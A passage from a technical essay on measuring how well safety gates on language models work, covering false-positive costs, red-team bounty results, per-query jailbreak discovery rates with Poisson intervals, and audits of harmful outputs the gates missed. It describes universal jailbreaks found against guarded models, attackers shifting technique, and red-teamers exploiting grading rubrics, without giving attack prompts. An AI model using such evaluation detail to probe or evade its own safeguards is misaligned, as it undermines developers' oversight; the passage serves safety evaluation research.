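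Comparisons between gates should also use the same underlying model. When Cunningham and colleagues compared their first exchange classifier with the older pair of classifiers, the new one guarded Claude Opus 4 and the old pair guarded Claude Sonnet 3.7. They argue that this makes little difference because robustness depends mainly on the classifier, but they would have needed to run both gates on both models to test that.

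### The cost in false positives

An attack success rate means little without the false positive rate, because a gate that refused everything would have an attack success rate of zero. Sharma and colleagues' figures vary widely with the version of the gate and the material they tested it on.

| Gate | Material | Refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Prototype | Claude.ai traffic | about 44% |
| Improved version for the same kind of weapons | Claude.ai traffic | about 1.74% |
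| Chemical-weapons gate | Claude.ai traffic | 0.38 points more than without the gate |
| Chemical-weapons gate | Chemistry conversations from WildChat | 3.4 points more than without the gate |
| Chemical-weapons gate | Chemistry questions from MMLU, a general-knowledge test | 1.50% |
| Chemical-weapons gate | Chemistry questions from GPQA, a graduate-level science test | 26.05% |

The prototype produced the 0.5% attack success rate while refusing 44% of traffic, which is too much for any company to run as a chat service. The improved version refused far less and did at least as well on the same red-team prompts. But the red-teamers had designed those prompts to get past the prototype, and Sharma and colleagues note that the improved version's results may therefore not be fully representative.

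For the chemical-weapons gate, the rise of 0.38 points is about 19 of the 5,000 conversations, so the true figure could plausibly be between 0.2 and 0.6 points. At 0.38 points, the gate would refuse 3,800 extra conversations per million. Even if 1,000 of those were harmful, nearly three-quarters of the extra refusals would be false positives.

The average also hides differences between users. Most people never ask about chemistry, but the gate would be a serious nuisance to a chemistry graduate student. Sharma and colleagues found that, at fixed robustness, larger classifiers generally refused fewer chemistry exam questions. They take the high GPQA figure as a sign that the classifier lacked the expertise to judge difficult material.

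### Filtering tokens by their expected safety

Some gates change the answer instead of blocking it. *Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding* (Einbinder, Davidov and colleagues, 2026) describes one that checks each token before adding it to the response. A small neural network uses the model's activations to estimate V_t, the probability that the finished response will be safe, given the prompt and the text so far. If the next token would bring V_t below a threshold c, the system rejects it and draws up to 39 more candidates, taking the first one that passes. If none passes, it uses the candidate with the highest value.

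If the values were exact, the chance of interfering with a response that would have been safe anyway would have a limit. Let p be the probability that the model's response to a given prompt is safe, and define

S_t = [(1 − V_t) / V_t] · [p / (1 − p)]

This ratio measures how much more likely the text so far is among unsafe responses than among safe ones. It starts at 1. Among responses that turn out safe, its average next value equals its current value, as in a fair bet. Ville's inequality states that such a quantity, if it can never be negative, reaches any level λ with a probability of at most 1/λ. Since V_t falls below c exactly when S_t exceeds (1 − c)/c · p/(1 − p), it follows that

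P(V_t ever falls below c | the response would be safe) ≤ c/(1 − c) · (1 − p)/p

For a prompt with p = 0.9 and a threshold of c = 0.3, the limit is 4.8%, however long the response is. But for a prompt that usually gets an unsafe answer, such as one with p = 0.2, the formula gives more than 100%, so it doesn't limit anything.

The values used in practice are only estimates, so Einbinder and colleagues set the threshold c from data. They generate responses without the filter, keep the safe ones and record the lowest estimated value in each. To limit false interventions to a share α, they choose c so that slightly less than that share of the recorded minimums fall below it. With 860 safe responses and α = 5%, at most 42 may fall below. The share of false interventions then stays within α on average, even if the estimates are poor, provided that new prompts and responses come from the same source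 as the calibration data.

The guarantee covers false positives but not misses, so a filter with a useless score could satisfy it without reducing harm. The table gives results for Mistral-7B, an open language model, on prompts from HH-RLHF, a public dataset. Without the filter, a judge model labelled 84% of responses harmless.

| Limit on false interventions (α) | Responses left unchanged | Judged harmless | Judged helpful |
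|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 83.2% | 83.0% | 50.0% |
| 25% | 63.6% | 89.5% | 47.5% |
| 45% | 44.2% | 93.5% | 45.0% |
| 65% | 31.4% | 96.0% | 43.0% |
| 85% | 12.8% | 96.0% | 42.0% |

Without the filter, 16% of responses were unsafe. At α = 5%, the filter changed 16.8% of responses. If it changed 5% of the safe ones, those made up about 4% of all responses. The other 12.6% would then have been unsafe responses, nearly four-fifths of the unsafe total. Yet the share of harmless responses did not rise, so the filter apparently replaced most unsafe responses with text that was usually unsafe too. In the formula, harm among flagged exchanges was therefore high with the gate off and nearly as high with it on.

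The threshold probably explains this. The filter requires only that the estimated chance of a safe ending stays above c, and a small α requires a low c. If c were 0.1, a replacement token could pass even if the response still had an 85% chance of ending unsafe.

At α = 45%, harmful responses fell 9.5 points, from 16% to 6.5%. The limit allows the filter to change 45% of safe responses, or about 38% of all responses, so it may have changed about four safe responses for every harmful one it removed. Many of those changes could be harmless rewording. The decline in helpfulness is also hard to interpret, because the researchers told the judge to count compliance with a harmful request as helpful.

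The filter could never make responses less safe on average if its values were exact, but with estimated values it can turn individual safe responses into unsafe ones. Einbinder and colleagues show three such cases, including one at α = 5% in which the original response discouraged making drug equipment and the filtered one began to explain how to make it. The same Llama model supplied the safety labels for training and graded the results, so the filter may have learned to produce responses that this model in particular rates as safe.

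### A random gate as a control

A gate may appear to work only because it acts often. Researchers can test for this by comparing it with a gate that acts equally often but at random.

A gate that stopped responses to a random 44% of prompts would lower an attack success rate from 14% to 7.8%. Sharma and colleagues' prototype reached 0.5%, so its refusals were far from random. In the example with 410 harmful exchanges in a million, a gate that flagged 500 exchanges at random would catch a harmful one in only about one run in five.

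There is no need to test random resampling experimentally either. If a filter rejected tokens regardless of their content and drew replacements from the same model, the replacements would follow the same probabilities as the originals, and the average rate of harm would not change. The improvement that Einbinder and colleagues found at α = 45% must therefore come from their scores, apart from sampling error.

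Steering does need an experiment, because every intervention pushes the model in the chosen direction. Eshraghi and colleagues limited the share of tokens each gate could steer and used the same direction, strength and layer for all the gates, so only the choice of tokens differed. Their two gates steer the tokens least in line with the desired behaviour, and one of them also takes recent tokens into account. They compared these gates with a random gate and with others that choose tokens by different signals, such as the model's uncertainty about the next word.

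With the smallest budgets, their two gates changed the behaviour two to three times as much as the random gate and the uncertainty gates did. The number of steered tokens does not explain this difference, and the researchers checked that their gates stayed within their budgets in the tests. With larger budgets, the results converged, which is partly unavoidable because two gates that each steer 80% of tokens must overlap on at least 60% of all tokens.

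The choice of tokens also affected text quality. Eshraghi and colleagues applied the steering meant to reduce toxicity while a model responded to ordinary instructions, then had two language models compare these responses with unsteered ones. Perplexity measures how predictable a text is to a language model, and lower values usually mean more fluent text.

| Tokens steered | Perplexity | Preferred to the unsteered response (GPT-5-mini / Claude Sonnet 4.6) |
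|---|---|---|
| None | 23.0 | – |
| Half, chosen at random | 30.2 | 50.1% / 52.3% |
| Half, chosen by the current token | 24.5 | 57.1% / 56.4% |
| Half, chosen with recent tokens included | 23.9 | 56.2% / 55.6% |
| All | 41.2 | 43.2% / 44.9% |

A random gate cannot show that the change in behaviour reduces harm. Eshraghi and colleagues measured the outcome with a separate toxicity or emotion classifier, whose score may fall because the text avoids certain words. They also tested whether steering could make a model express fear or sadness, which is unrelated to safety. They found evidence that well-chosen tokens give more control for the same number of interventions. To measure harm reduction, researchers could keep the random gate and have a judge decide which outputs are harmful.

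### A control for the style of the training text

Training on written principles can change a model for reasons unrelated to the principles. The text's style, format and typical length can affect the model, and almost any additional training can make it less likely to refuse. In *Constitutional Adapters* (2026), Lowet, who worked in Anthropic's fellowship programme, and Kurzeja used a second body of text to separate these effects from those of the principles.

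Claude Opus 5 wrote about 18,000 advice conversations and stories in which an AI follows the constitution that Anthropic wrote for Claude, which describes broadly how the model should behave rather than listing restricted topics. For the control, the same model wrote a similar number of documents based on a handbook of careful work, with no content about values. The two collections had similar lengths and formats, and the training examples included no harmful requests or jailbreaks.

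The researchers trained a small add-on for a language model on each collection, then subtracted one add-on from the other to cancel whatever both collections teach, such as writing style. They did this with two kinds of add-on, one that changes the model's weights and one that steers its activations by an amount that depends on the current token. If the control add-on had improved resistance to jailbreaks as much as the constitutional one, the principles would have contributed nothing to the improvement.

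The control add-ons made the model less resistant to attacks. In conversations where an attacker adapted over several turns, the constitutional add-ons raised the defence success rate by about 15 percentage points, and the versions with the control subtracted raised it by about 30. If the effects simply add up, the control lowered the rate by about 15 points.

The control therefore rules out the style of the text as the source of the improvement. The extra gain from the subtraction, however, may have come from making the model more likely to refuse in general, because the control add-ons made it refuse fewer harmless requests as well as fewer attacks. At the default strength, the combined add-ons and an older steering method based on a single refusal direction both increased refusals of harmless requests, by 10 to 18 points.

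The older method and the combined add-ons caused similar rises in refusals of harmless requests, but the add-ons improved the defence against the adaptive attacks more than three times as much. A general tendency to refuse is therefore unlikely to explain the whole gain. A stricter test would adjust each method until both refused the same share of harmless requests, then compare their defences. The add-ons have a strength setting that makes this possible. Lowet and Kurzeja found that raising it improved the defence but also increased refusals of harmless requests.

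The 10 to 18 points come from two collections of harmless requests that look dangerous, so the increase in ordinary use should be smaller. But the add-ons also lowered scores on tests of coding and using software tools. An add-on that is always active can change any response, so the formula for a gate that leaves unflagged outputs alone does not apply to it. Researchers have to compare all responses, including those to requests nobody would flag.

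### From a fixed set of attacks to ordinary traffic

A fall in attack success on a test set is an average over the attacks in that set. If s_k is the share of all harm that comes from attacks of type k, and r_k is the share of that harm the gate removes, the total share removed is

R = Σ s_k · r_k

Suppose a gate removes 98% of the harm from single disguised prompts and 30% of the harm from long conversations that escalate slowly. On a test set where disguised prompts cause 90% of the harm and long conversations cause the rest, the gate removes 91% overall. If the two types cause equal amounts of harm in live traffic, the same gate removes only 64%. Evaluators therefore need to know the mix of harms in live traffic, including the kinds the gate misses, before they can apply a test result to it.

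Input length alone can change the result. Lowet and Kurzeja found that a written safety instruction at the start of a conversation protected the model about as well as their add-ons when the attack was short. They then inserted passages from old books between the instruction and the attack. The protection weakened as the passages grew longer, until the model did worse with the instruction than without it, given the same passages. The add-ons, which act at every token, remained effective. Long inputs are common in practice. Sharma and colleagues found that inputs averaged about 19,300 tokens in a sample of 1,000 exchanges from Claude.ai.

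Training directly on known attacks can give similarly disappointing results. Before using a constitution, Lowet and Kurzeja trained add-ons on harmful requests that the model had refused and on jailbreaks that had succeeded. These add-ons worked poorly against jailbreaks that were not in the training data.

A fixed set of prompts also doesn't show how people may adapt to a gate. Once a gate blocks the most popular technique, attackers have a reason to use another, so the mix of attacks shifts towards those with a low r_k. In the example, if everyone who had used disguised prompts switched to slow escalation and produced as much harm as before, the share of harm removed would fall to 30%, even though the gate had not changed.

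## Human red-teaming as a search for missed harm

Developers pay people to look for attacks missing from their fixed test sets. Unlike a stored prompt, a person can see what the gate blocks, change approach and try again. Cunningham and colleagues argue that developers need regular human red-teaming as well as automated tests.

The failures people find differ in how much they would help an attacker. Cunningham and colleagues measured how two successful attacks affected Claude Opus 4's score on GPQA Diamond, a science test. The score fell from 74.2% to 49% under one attack and to 32.3% under the other. Guessing among four options would score 25%, so an attacker using the second method would have been getting answers from a badly impaired model. The researchers still considered the difference between the two attacks worrying, since it suggests that attackers could find methods that impair the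 model less.

### The 2025 programme

Sharma and colleagues ran their search through HackerOne, a company that organises bug bounties. About 800 people applied and 405 received invitations. The researchers estimate that 183 were active, meaning they sent at least 15 queries and the classifiers blocked them at least three times. All participants received the same ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and a report could earn up to $15,000 depending on how many of them it answered.

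The time spent red-teaming is also an estimate. Sharma and colleagues counted the blocks of time in which each person used the system, then calibrated the totals against hours that participants reported in a paid survey. They estimated 4,720 hours, with a 90% interval from 3,242 to 7,417. The abstract's "over 3,000 hours" is close to the bottom of that range, but the researchers warn that self-reported hours may have inflated the whole estimate.

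None of the 113 reports answered all ten questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model, and nine answered more than six. When the researchers required the full detail of an unguarded model, no report answered more than five questions, and no participant answered more than six across all their reports.

These totals depend heavily on the choice of questions. At half detail, more than 30 reports answered the easiest question and only four answered the hardest. Because every question had at least four successful reports, a group that shared its methods could have collected half-detailed answers to all ten, even though no single method produced them all.

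The value of those answers is doubtful. Sharma and colleagues say that the highest-scoring reports mostly exploited weaknesses in the rubric grading instead of getting past the classifier. The programme therefore probably overstated the harm that got through. Red-teamers also spent some of the 4,720 hours finding weaknesses in the grading, which left fewer hours for finding weaknesses in the classifier.

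The incentives also limited the search. The programme paid out $95,000, or about $20 per estimated hour. Participants earned their money once they reached half detail, so they had little reason to develop an attack further. But the researchers gave them help that an ordinary attacker would lack. They described the system's architecture and, for most of the programme, told participants which answers had passed and let them try once more.

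The most important qualification is that the prototype refused 44% of ordinary traffic. In the 2026 study, Cunningham and colleagues tested a system of the same general design, with separate input and output classifiers, at thresholds that refused 0.1% of WildChat conversations. Red-teamers found four attacks that got answers to all the target questions at half detail. The questions and rewards had also changed, so the lower refusal rate may not be the only reason the attacks succeeded, but the prototype's clean record clearly did not carry over to a usable version. Anthropic also mentions one universal jailbreak from a bug bounty on its first-generation classifiers.

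### Failures per million queries

Cunningham and colleagues counted "high-risk vulnerabilities", attacks that drew answers to at least six of eight target questions at half detail. They divided the count by the number of queries because some systems received far more attempts than others. They report that the production system had the lowest rate of the four.

With so few failures, the rates are very uncertain. If failures occur independently and at a constant rate, their number follows a Poisson distribution, in which the probability of seeing k failures when μ are expected is

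P(k) = e^(−μ) · μᵏ / k!

A 95% interval contains the values of μ that are reasonably compatible with the count. If μ were at the lower end, we would see the observed number of failures or more only 2.5% of the time. If μ were at the upper end, we would see the observed number or fewer only 2.5% of the time. For one failure, the interval runs from 0.025 to 5.57. Dividing both ends by the number of queries gives the intervals in the last column.

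| System | Queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Of these, answered all eight questions | Rate per million queries | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 4 | 18.7 | 10.0 to 32.0 |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 1 | 8.8 | 1.1 to 32.0 |
| Two-stage system | 569,000 | 5 | 0 | 8.8 | 2.9 to 20.5 |
| Production system | 198,000 | 1 | 0 | 5.1 | 0.1 to 28.1 |

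All four intervals overlap. Two intervals can overlap even when the rates really differ, so it is better to compare the oldest and newest systems directly. Together they had 14 failures, and the production system received 22% of their combined queries. If the two systems were equally vulnerable, each failure would have a 22% chance of being the production system's. The probability that it would have at most one of the 14 is

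0.778¹⁴ + 14 × 0.222 × 0.778¹³ ≈ 0.15

This is the one-sided p-value, and it is too high to rule out chance. The production system's true rate could be anywhere from less than a hundredth of the old system's to 1.8 times as high. One report more or less would have changed the p-value substantially. With no failures instead of one, it would have been 0.04. A search twice as long that found two failures would have given about 0.05.

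The evidence for the newer design looks stronger if we pool the three systems that read the prompt and response together. They had eight failures in 993,000 queries, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the older design (one-sided p-value of about 0.045). This is modest evidence of an improvement, and the grouping was chosen after the results were known.

All these calculations treat queries as independent, which they are not. A red-teamer may send hundreds of queries while developing one idea, then submit several versions of it. If the 13 failures of the old system were variations on four ideas, there would be only four independent discoveries, and the upper end of the interval would be about nine times the lower end instead of three times.

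The rounds also differed in ways that could move the rate in either direction:

- The four systems guarded three different Claude models.
- For the last two systems, Anthropic replaced four of the eight questions and gave participants the old ones, with their rubrics, to practise on. This should have made people better at finding failures.
- Anthropic raised the top reward to $35,000 but cut the rewards for attacks that answered fewer questions. An attack that answers six of eight still counts as a high-risk vulnerability, so people had less reason to report some of the failures being counted.
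- Participants no longer used up credits when they sent queries. If they sent more queries for each idea as a result, the rate per query would fall without any change in the gate.

The number of queries counted depends partly on how strict the classifiers are. Cunningham and colleagues counted only queries from users whom the classifiers had refused more than 5% of the time, to exclude people who were using the free access for other purposes. Stricter classifiers would push more users above 5%, which would add queries to the denominator and lower the rate per query.

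### Time to discovery

Hours of work reflect an attacker's effort more closely than the number of queries does. Red-teamers reported that the four attacks that got answers to every question from the old system took an average of 27 hours. The only such attack on the exchange classifier took 100 hours. High-risk vulnerabilities in the two-stage system took an average of 33 hours to find, and the only one in the production system took 30.

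These averages include only people who succeeded. Red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the production system and found one failure. That total is almost 60 times the figure for the person who found it. Someone planning an attack would not know in advance whether they would succeed, so the total is a better guide to the expected time per failure for a similar group. But a single failure is compatible with an expected time of anywhere from about 300 hours to more than 60,000.

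Cunningham and colleagues also point out that the production system had the longest minimum discovery time of the four systems. Chance alone would tend to produce this result, because the production system had only one failure, and the fastest of 13 discoveries is usually faster than a single discovery. If discovery times for every system followed an exponential distribution with an average of 30 hours, the fastest of 13 discoveries would take 2.3 hours on average, and a single discovery would take 30.

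### When a search finds nothing

Nobody in the bounty programme found an attack that got the two-stage system to answer all eight questions. At the old system's rate, 569,000 queries would have produced about 3.3 such attacks, with only a 4% chance of none. This looks like good evidence that the two-stage system was better protected, although Cunningham and colleagues report in a footnote that expert red-teamers outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks for it, using substantial effort and automated tools.

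The programme found no such attacks on the production system either, but this evidence is weaker. At the old rate, 198,000 queries would have produced about 1.1 attacks, and the chance of finding none would have been about one in three.

A Poisson interval describes what would happen if the same kind of people sent more of the same kind of queries. It does not cover a more skilled group, or one with better tools, because that group would search a different range of attacks. The original group's queries, however many, cannot show how likely the new group is to succeed.

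Timm and colleagues tested how much the search method affects the number of universal jailbreaks found. They counted a jailbreak as universal if it succeeded on more than 75% of requests in at least one area of misuse. On the two models where both methods found any, combining techniques under expert guidance produced about ten times as many as random search. Neither method found one on GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.8.

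The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, did find one in GPT-5.5. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that it worked on every malicious cybersecurity request in the test and took six hours to develop. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but the institute could not verify how well the final version worked. The updates, the difference in methods, or both may explain why Timm and colleagues found nothing.

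Their judge missed a third of successful attacks in biology, so it could also have hidden some failures. If it missed a third for every jailbreak, a jailbreak that worked on all biological requests would appear to succeed on 67% and would not count as universal. The judge must sometimes do better, because the leaderboard lists universal jailbreaks in biology for Grok 4.3. Still, a count of zero is weaker evidence in biology than in cybersecurity, where the judge missed fewer attacks.

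### Results from outside testers

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, says that the institute's testers had found universal jailbreaks in every system they had examined. Some systems, however, took much longer to break than earlier ones. An expert needed 10 minutes to break one system's safeguards against biological misuse and more than seven hours to break those of a system released six months later. The institute attributes such improvements to extra layers of protection, including Constitutional Classifiers. It also cautions that a model's compliance with a harmful request may not indicate risk, because the answer may be wrong or too difficult for a novice to use.

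Protection against one kind of misuse is also weak evidence of protection against another. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk by one of the institute's researchers, Davies (2025) gave jailbreak times of about five hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content. A gate trained on a constitution about weapons would probably leave a similar gap.

Better tools can quickly make these times out of date. In February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Anyone with a program that does part of the search needs fewer hours than an expert needed without it.

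Developers automate the search too. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes models whose safeguards include classifiers that read activations and can interrupt an answer while the model is writing it. OpenAI used more than 700,000 GPU hours to look for universal jailbreaks. When someone reports a jailbreak, the company reproduces it, changes the safeguards and tests again. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI retested earlier jailbreaks and says the new model is significantly more robust. Retesting can confirm that a known weakness is closed, but the attack is then part of a fixed test set, and someone still has to search for new attacks.

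Claude Fable 5 underwent one of the largest red-teaming efforts involving outsiders. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, the US government, the UK AI Security Institute, private organisations and Anthropic's own staff spent thousands of hours testing its safeguards before its launch in June 2026, and none found a universal jailbreak for cybersecurity. Soon after the launch, the US government received a report of a possible narrow jailbreak and ordered Anthropic to suspend access for foreign nationals. Anthropic says that the method revealed only minor, already known vulnerabilities, and that it expects someone to find a universal jailbreak eventually. Testers can fail to find a universal jailbreak while narrower ones remain, and in this case Anthropic and the government disagreed about how much a narrow one mattered.

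### Why a discovery rate is not a rate of harm

A successful search proves that a failure exists, and the hours spent give a rough idea of the effort needed to find it. The search does not show how often users receive harmful answers. The production system's rate of 5.1 per million counts only attack strategies that obtained answers to at least six questions. A strategy that obtained two harmful answers would not be counted, although both answers would be misses.

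The number of people who use a strategy matters more than the number of queries it took to find. Suppose someone finds one after 100,000 queries and posts it online, and 5,000 people each use it once to get a harmful answer. The discovery rate is 10 per million queries, but there are 5,000 harmful outputs. If the finder had reported it privately and the developer had fixed it that day, the discovery rate would have been the same, but there might have been no harmful outputs beyond those in the test.

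Ordinary users also ask about things the red-teamers had no reason to try. Participants were working for money on eight fixed questions, so they would be unlikely to come across a harmful answer to an unrelated question asked without any attempt to evade the gate. Finding those answers requires a sample of ordinary traffic that includes exchanges the gate did not flag.

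## Counting the harmful outputs that the gate never flagged

An operator who reviews only flagged exchanges learns how often the flags were correct, but nothing about the harmful exchanges the gate missed. Each exchange is either harmful or harmless, and either flagged or unflagged, which gives four groups.

| | Harmful | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | a | b |
| Not flagged | c | d |

Reviewing the flagged exchanges separates the harmful ones (a) from the harmless ones (b). This gives the precision, a / (a + b), which is the share of flags that were correct. The operator can't calculate the miss rate, c / (a + c), from this review because only the total number of unflagged exchanges, c + d, is known, not how many were harmful (c). If the gate flags 500 of a million exchanges, the other 999,500 could include no harmful ones or thousands.

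Medical researchers call this partial verification. Doctors confirm prostate cancer with a biopsy, but recommend one only to men whose blood test result is above a threshold. Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, point out that researchers therefore know little about how many men below the threshold have cancer.

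*Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies* explains that checking only some cases leaves predictive values such as precision unbiased if the decision to check a case depends only on the test result. An operator who reviews a random sample of flags therefore gets an unbiased estimate of the gate's precision. An operator who reviews only the flags that users complained about will probably underestimate it, because people whom the gate stopped by mistake have more reason to complain.

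### The Begg–Greenes correction

If doctors also check some people who tested negative, researchers can estimate how many cases the test missed. Cronin and Vickers give an invented example in which 500 patients have a scan. Of the 100 with abnormal scans, 75 have a biopsy, which finds cancer in 50. Of the 400 with normal scans, only 40 have a biopsy, which finds cancer in five. Among the patients who had a biopsy, the scan detected 50 of 55 cancers, or 91%.

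That figure is too high because most patients with normal scans never had a biopsy. Two researchers, Begg and Greenes, proposed a correction in 1983:

sensitivity = n₁p₁ / (n₁p₁ + n₂p₂)

Here n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of patients with abnormal and normal scans, and p₁ and p₂ are the shares of biopsies in each group that found cancer. This gives about 67 cancers among the 100 patients with abnormal scans and 50 among the 400 with normal scans, so the scan caught only 57% of the cancers.

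Day, Eldred-Evans and colleagues (2022), in *Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures*, explain that this assumes that, among people with the same test results, the chance of having a biopsy does not depend on whether they have the disease. An operator who reads unflagged exchanges only after someone reports a problem would violate this assumption, because harm is much more common in the reported exchanges than in the rest.

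The correction also needs definitive test results for enough of the cases that screened negative. Day and colleagues analysed a study in which 403 men each had three screening tests. All three were negative for 221 men, and only one of these men had a biopsy, because software had found a lesion on his scan. Depending on his biopsy result, the formula would estimate that either none or all of the other 220 had cancer. Day and colleagues recommend giving the definitive test to a random sample of people who screen negative.

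Even with a random sample, the correction is unstable when there are few misses. If the 40 biopsies after normal scans had found two cancers instead of five, the corrected sensitivity would be 77%; with one it would be 87%, and with none 100%. Cronin and Vickers also simulated studies of 5,000 patients in which 10% had the definitive test. The corrected estimates of overall accuracy were about as imprecise as those from a study of 100 patients who all had the test.

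A gate is an extreme case of this. Suppose a gate flags 500 of a million exchanges, 400 of them harmful, and the operator reads a random 10,000 of the unflagged ones. If none of those is harmful, the corrected estimate is that the gate caught 100% of the harmful exchanges. Each harmful exchange in the sample represents about 100 in the unflagged traffic, so finding one lowers the estimate to 80%, and finding two lowers it to 67%.

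### Figures from live traffic

Cunningham and colleagues could have audited unflagged exchanges during their shadow deployment in December 2025. They report the share of traffic that the system flagged (0.05%) and the share that the probe escalated (about 5.5%), but not how many flags were correct or how many harmful exchanges went unflagged.

A flag rate includes both correct and incorrect flags, so it is hard to interpret on its own. Cunningham and colleagues report refusal rates on production traffic of 0.073% for the separate input and output classifiers, 0.038% for the exchange classifier and 0.036% for the first two-stage system. The newest system's rate is about two-fifths higher than that of the first two-stage system. The newest system may catch more harm or raise more false alarms, or users may have been making different requests. Reading a sample of each system's flags would help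 separate these explanations but would not show how much harm either system missed.

At the published rates, the system would flag 500 of every million exchanges. The probe would escalate another 54,500 that the system then passed, and only the probe would score the remaining 945,000. Misses could be in either of these last two groups.

### Random audits

The simplest way to estimate the misses is to read a random sample of unflagged exchanges. If a share r of them is harmful, the chance that a sample of n contains no harmful exchange is

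(1 − r)ⁿ ≈ e^(−rn)

Setting this to 5% gives n ≈ 3/r, often called the rule of three. A reviewer who reads n exchanges and finds none harmful can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 3/n. The table assumes that one in 100,000 unflagged exchanges is harmful and that a reviewer needs two minutes per exchange, which is optimistic for long conversations.

| Exchanges read | Chance of finding no miss | Upper limit on the rate if there are none | Reviewer hours |
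|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 97% | 100 in 100,000 | 100 |
| 10,000 | 90% | 30 in 100,000 | 333 |
| 100,000 | 37% | 3 in 100,000 | 3,333 |
| 300,000 | 5% | 1 in 100,000 | 10,000 |

Measuring the rate of missed harmful outputs takes far more work than finding one example. If the sample contains k misses, the standard error of the estimated rate is about 1/√k of the rate. A standard error of 10% of the rate therefore requires about 100 misses, or ten million exchanges at one miss per 100,000.

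A small audit can still rule out a gate that misses many harmful exchanges. If the gate misses ten harmful exchanges in a million, a random audit of 10,000 unflagged exchanges will probably find none. If the gate misses 600 in a million, the audit will find about six, and the chance of finding none is 0.25%.

A language model could screen the sample first and pass on only the exchanges it classifies as harmful. But if it wrongly marked 1% of harmless exchanges, people would have to check about 3,000 false alarms in a sample of 300,000 to find three real misses, and they would not see any that the model had failed to mark.

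### Sampling by score

If misses tend to have fairly high scores, an operator can find more of them by reading more of the exchanges that came close to the threshold. The sample then no longer represents the traffic, but the operator can correct for this with the Horvitz–Thompson estimate:

estimated misses = Σ 1/πᵢ, summed over the misses in the sample

Here πᵢ is the probability that exchange i enters the sample. If the operator read one in six exchanges from a group, each miss found in that group counts as six. The estimate is correct on average as long as every exchange had some chance of being selected.

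Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025) use a simple version of this in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, where they train models to solve maths problems. Their rule-based checker sometimes rejects a correct answer, for example because of its format. To estimate how many correct answers were rejected, they send a random share q of the rejected answers to a small language model and divide the number it accepts by q. A small sample is enough because the errors are common. They cite an analysis in which more than 38% of the answers that such a checker rejected were correct, so even 100 rechecks would find dozens.

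Rare errors are much harder to count. Suppose the million exchanges in the shadow deployment contained ten misses, eight among the 54,500 that the probe escalated and two among the roughly 945,000 that it did not. Suppose also that the operator has time to read 10,000 unflagged exchanges.

| How the operator divides the 10,000 | Misses found, on average | Standard error of the estimated total |
|---|---|---|
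| In proportion to the size of each group | 0.1 | 31 |
| 9,000 escalated, 1,000 not escalated | 1.3 | 44 |
| 3,200 escalated, 6,800 not escalated | 0.5 | 20 |

Reading mostly escalated exchanges finds the most misses but gives the least precise estimate of their total, because each miss found among the other exchanges adds 945 to the estimate, compared with six for an escalated one. The last row follows Neyman allocation, which sets each group's share of the sample in proportion to its size times the standard deviation within it. *Behavioral Event Detection and Rate Estimation for Autonomous Vehicle Evaluation* (2023) mentions this as an option for reviewing the driving records of Waymo's self-driving cars. Even with this allocation, a standard error of 20 on a true total of ten is too large for the estimate to be much use.

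The results are worse if all ten misses have low scores. The operator who reads 9,000 escalated exchanges would then have a 99% chance of finding no misses. With no misses in the sample, the estimate and its usual estimated standard error would both be zero.

There is evidence that missed harmful outputs often have low scores. In *Regime-Conditional Verification*, Sandoval and Topcu (2026) trained small probes to predict when an open safety classifier had given a wrong verdict. Some probes used only the classifier's confidence score, and others used its internal activations. The probes that used activations caught more of the missed harm in all 12 comparisons, by 9 to 49 percentage points. Sandoval and Topcu explain that the classifier is often confident that the harmful items it misses are safe, so its score does little to identify them.

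An operator could therefore use such a probe's estimate of error, instead of the gate's score, to choose which exchanges to read. In the main experiments, with three classifiers and two datasets, the probes caught between 29% and 81% of the harmful items that the classifiers had missed. An audit would still need to sample the rest of the traffic, which would contain the misses that the probe didn't catch.

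### Redwood Research's estimate from 2022

An earlier experiment shows how much labelling it takes to measure a low failure rate directly. *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) describes a system built at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, that wrote one-sentence continuations of short story excerpts. A classifier rejected any continuation that seemed to introduce an injury, and the system then tried again, up to 100 times.

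To test the classifier, people labelled 100,033 randomly sampled snippets of about four sentences, each containing an excerpt and a continuation. Two people labelled each snippet, and a third settled the 391 disagreements. The continuation introduced an injury in 2,447 snippets, and the researchers' baseline classifier missed two of these. It also rejected about a quarter of harmless continuations, which would be far too many for a chat service.

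The share of accepted snippets that contain an injury is not quite the system's failure rate. If the classifier rejects 90% of the continuations for some excerpt, only one in ten will appear among the accepted snippets in the test. In use, however, the system keeps trying until one passes, so that excerpt nearly always produces an output. Ziegler and colleagues corrected for this by giving each accepted snippet a weight:

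w(x) = 1 / p_accept(x)

failure rate = Σ w(x) over the misses / Σ w(x) over all accepted snippets

They estimated p_accept, the chance that the classifier accepts a continuation of excerpt x, by generating 100 continuations, so the weights ranged from 1 to 100. The estimated failure rate was 3.0 per 100,000, with a 95% interval from 0 to 7.0 per 100,000.

The researchers warn that the interval is probably too narrow. They calculated it by bootstrapping, which means repeatedly resampling their existing data, so if that data contained no misses with a high weight, none of the new samples would either. The weights add up to roughly the number of snippets in the test, about 100,000, so the two misses must have had a combined weight of about three. One more miss with a weight of 100 would have raised the estimate to about one in 1,000, more than 30 times as high.

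These weights account for repeated attempts, so the method suits gates that resample text, such as CARE. They do not replace the Horvitz–Thompson weights, which account for how an auditor chose what to read. An auditor who sampled by score and tested a resampling gate would need both sets of weights.

The test also could not rank the classifiers, because three of the four versions missed two injuries and the other missed three. Ziegler and colleagues conclude that random sampling is a very inefficient way to measure classifiers this reliable. There were also few misses compared with the 391 snippets on which labellers had disagreed, so the number of misses could have doubled if the third person had decided a few of those snippets differently.

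### A second detector

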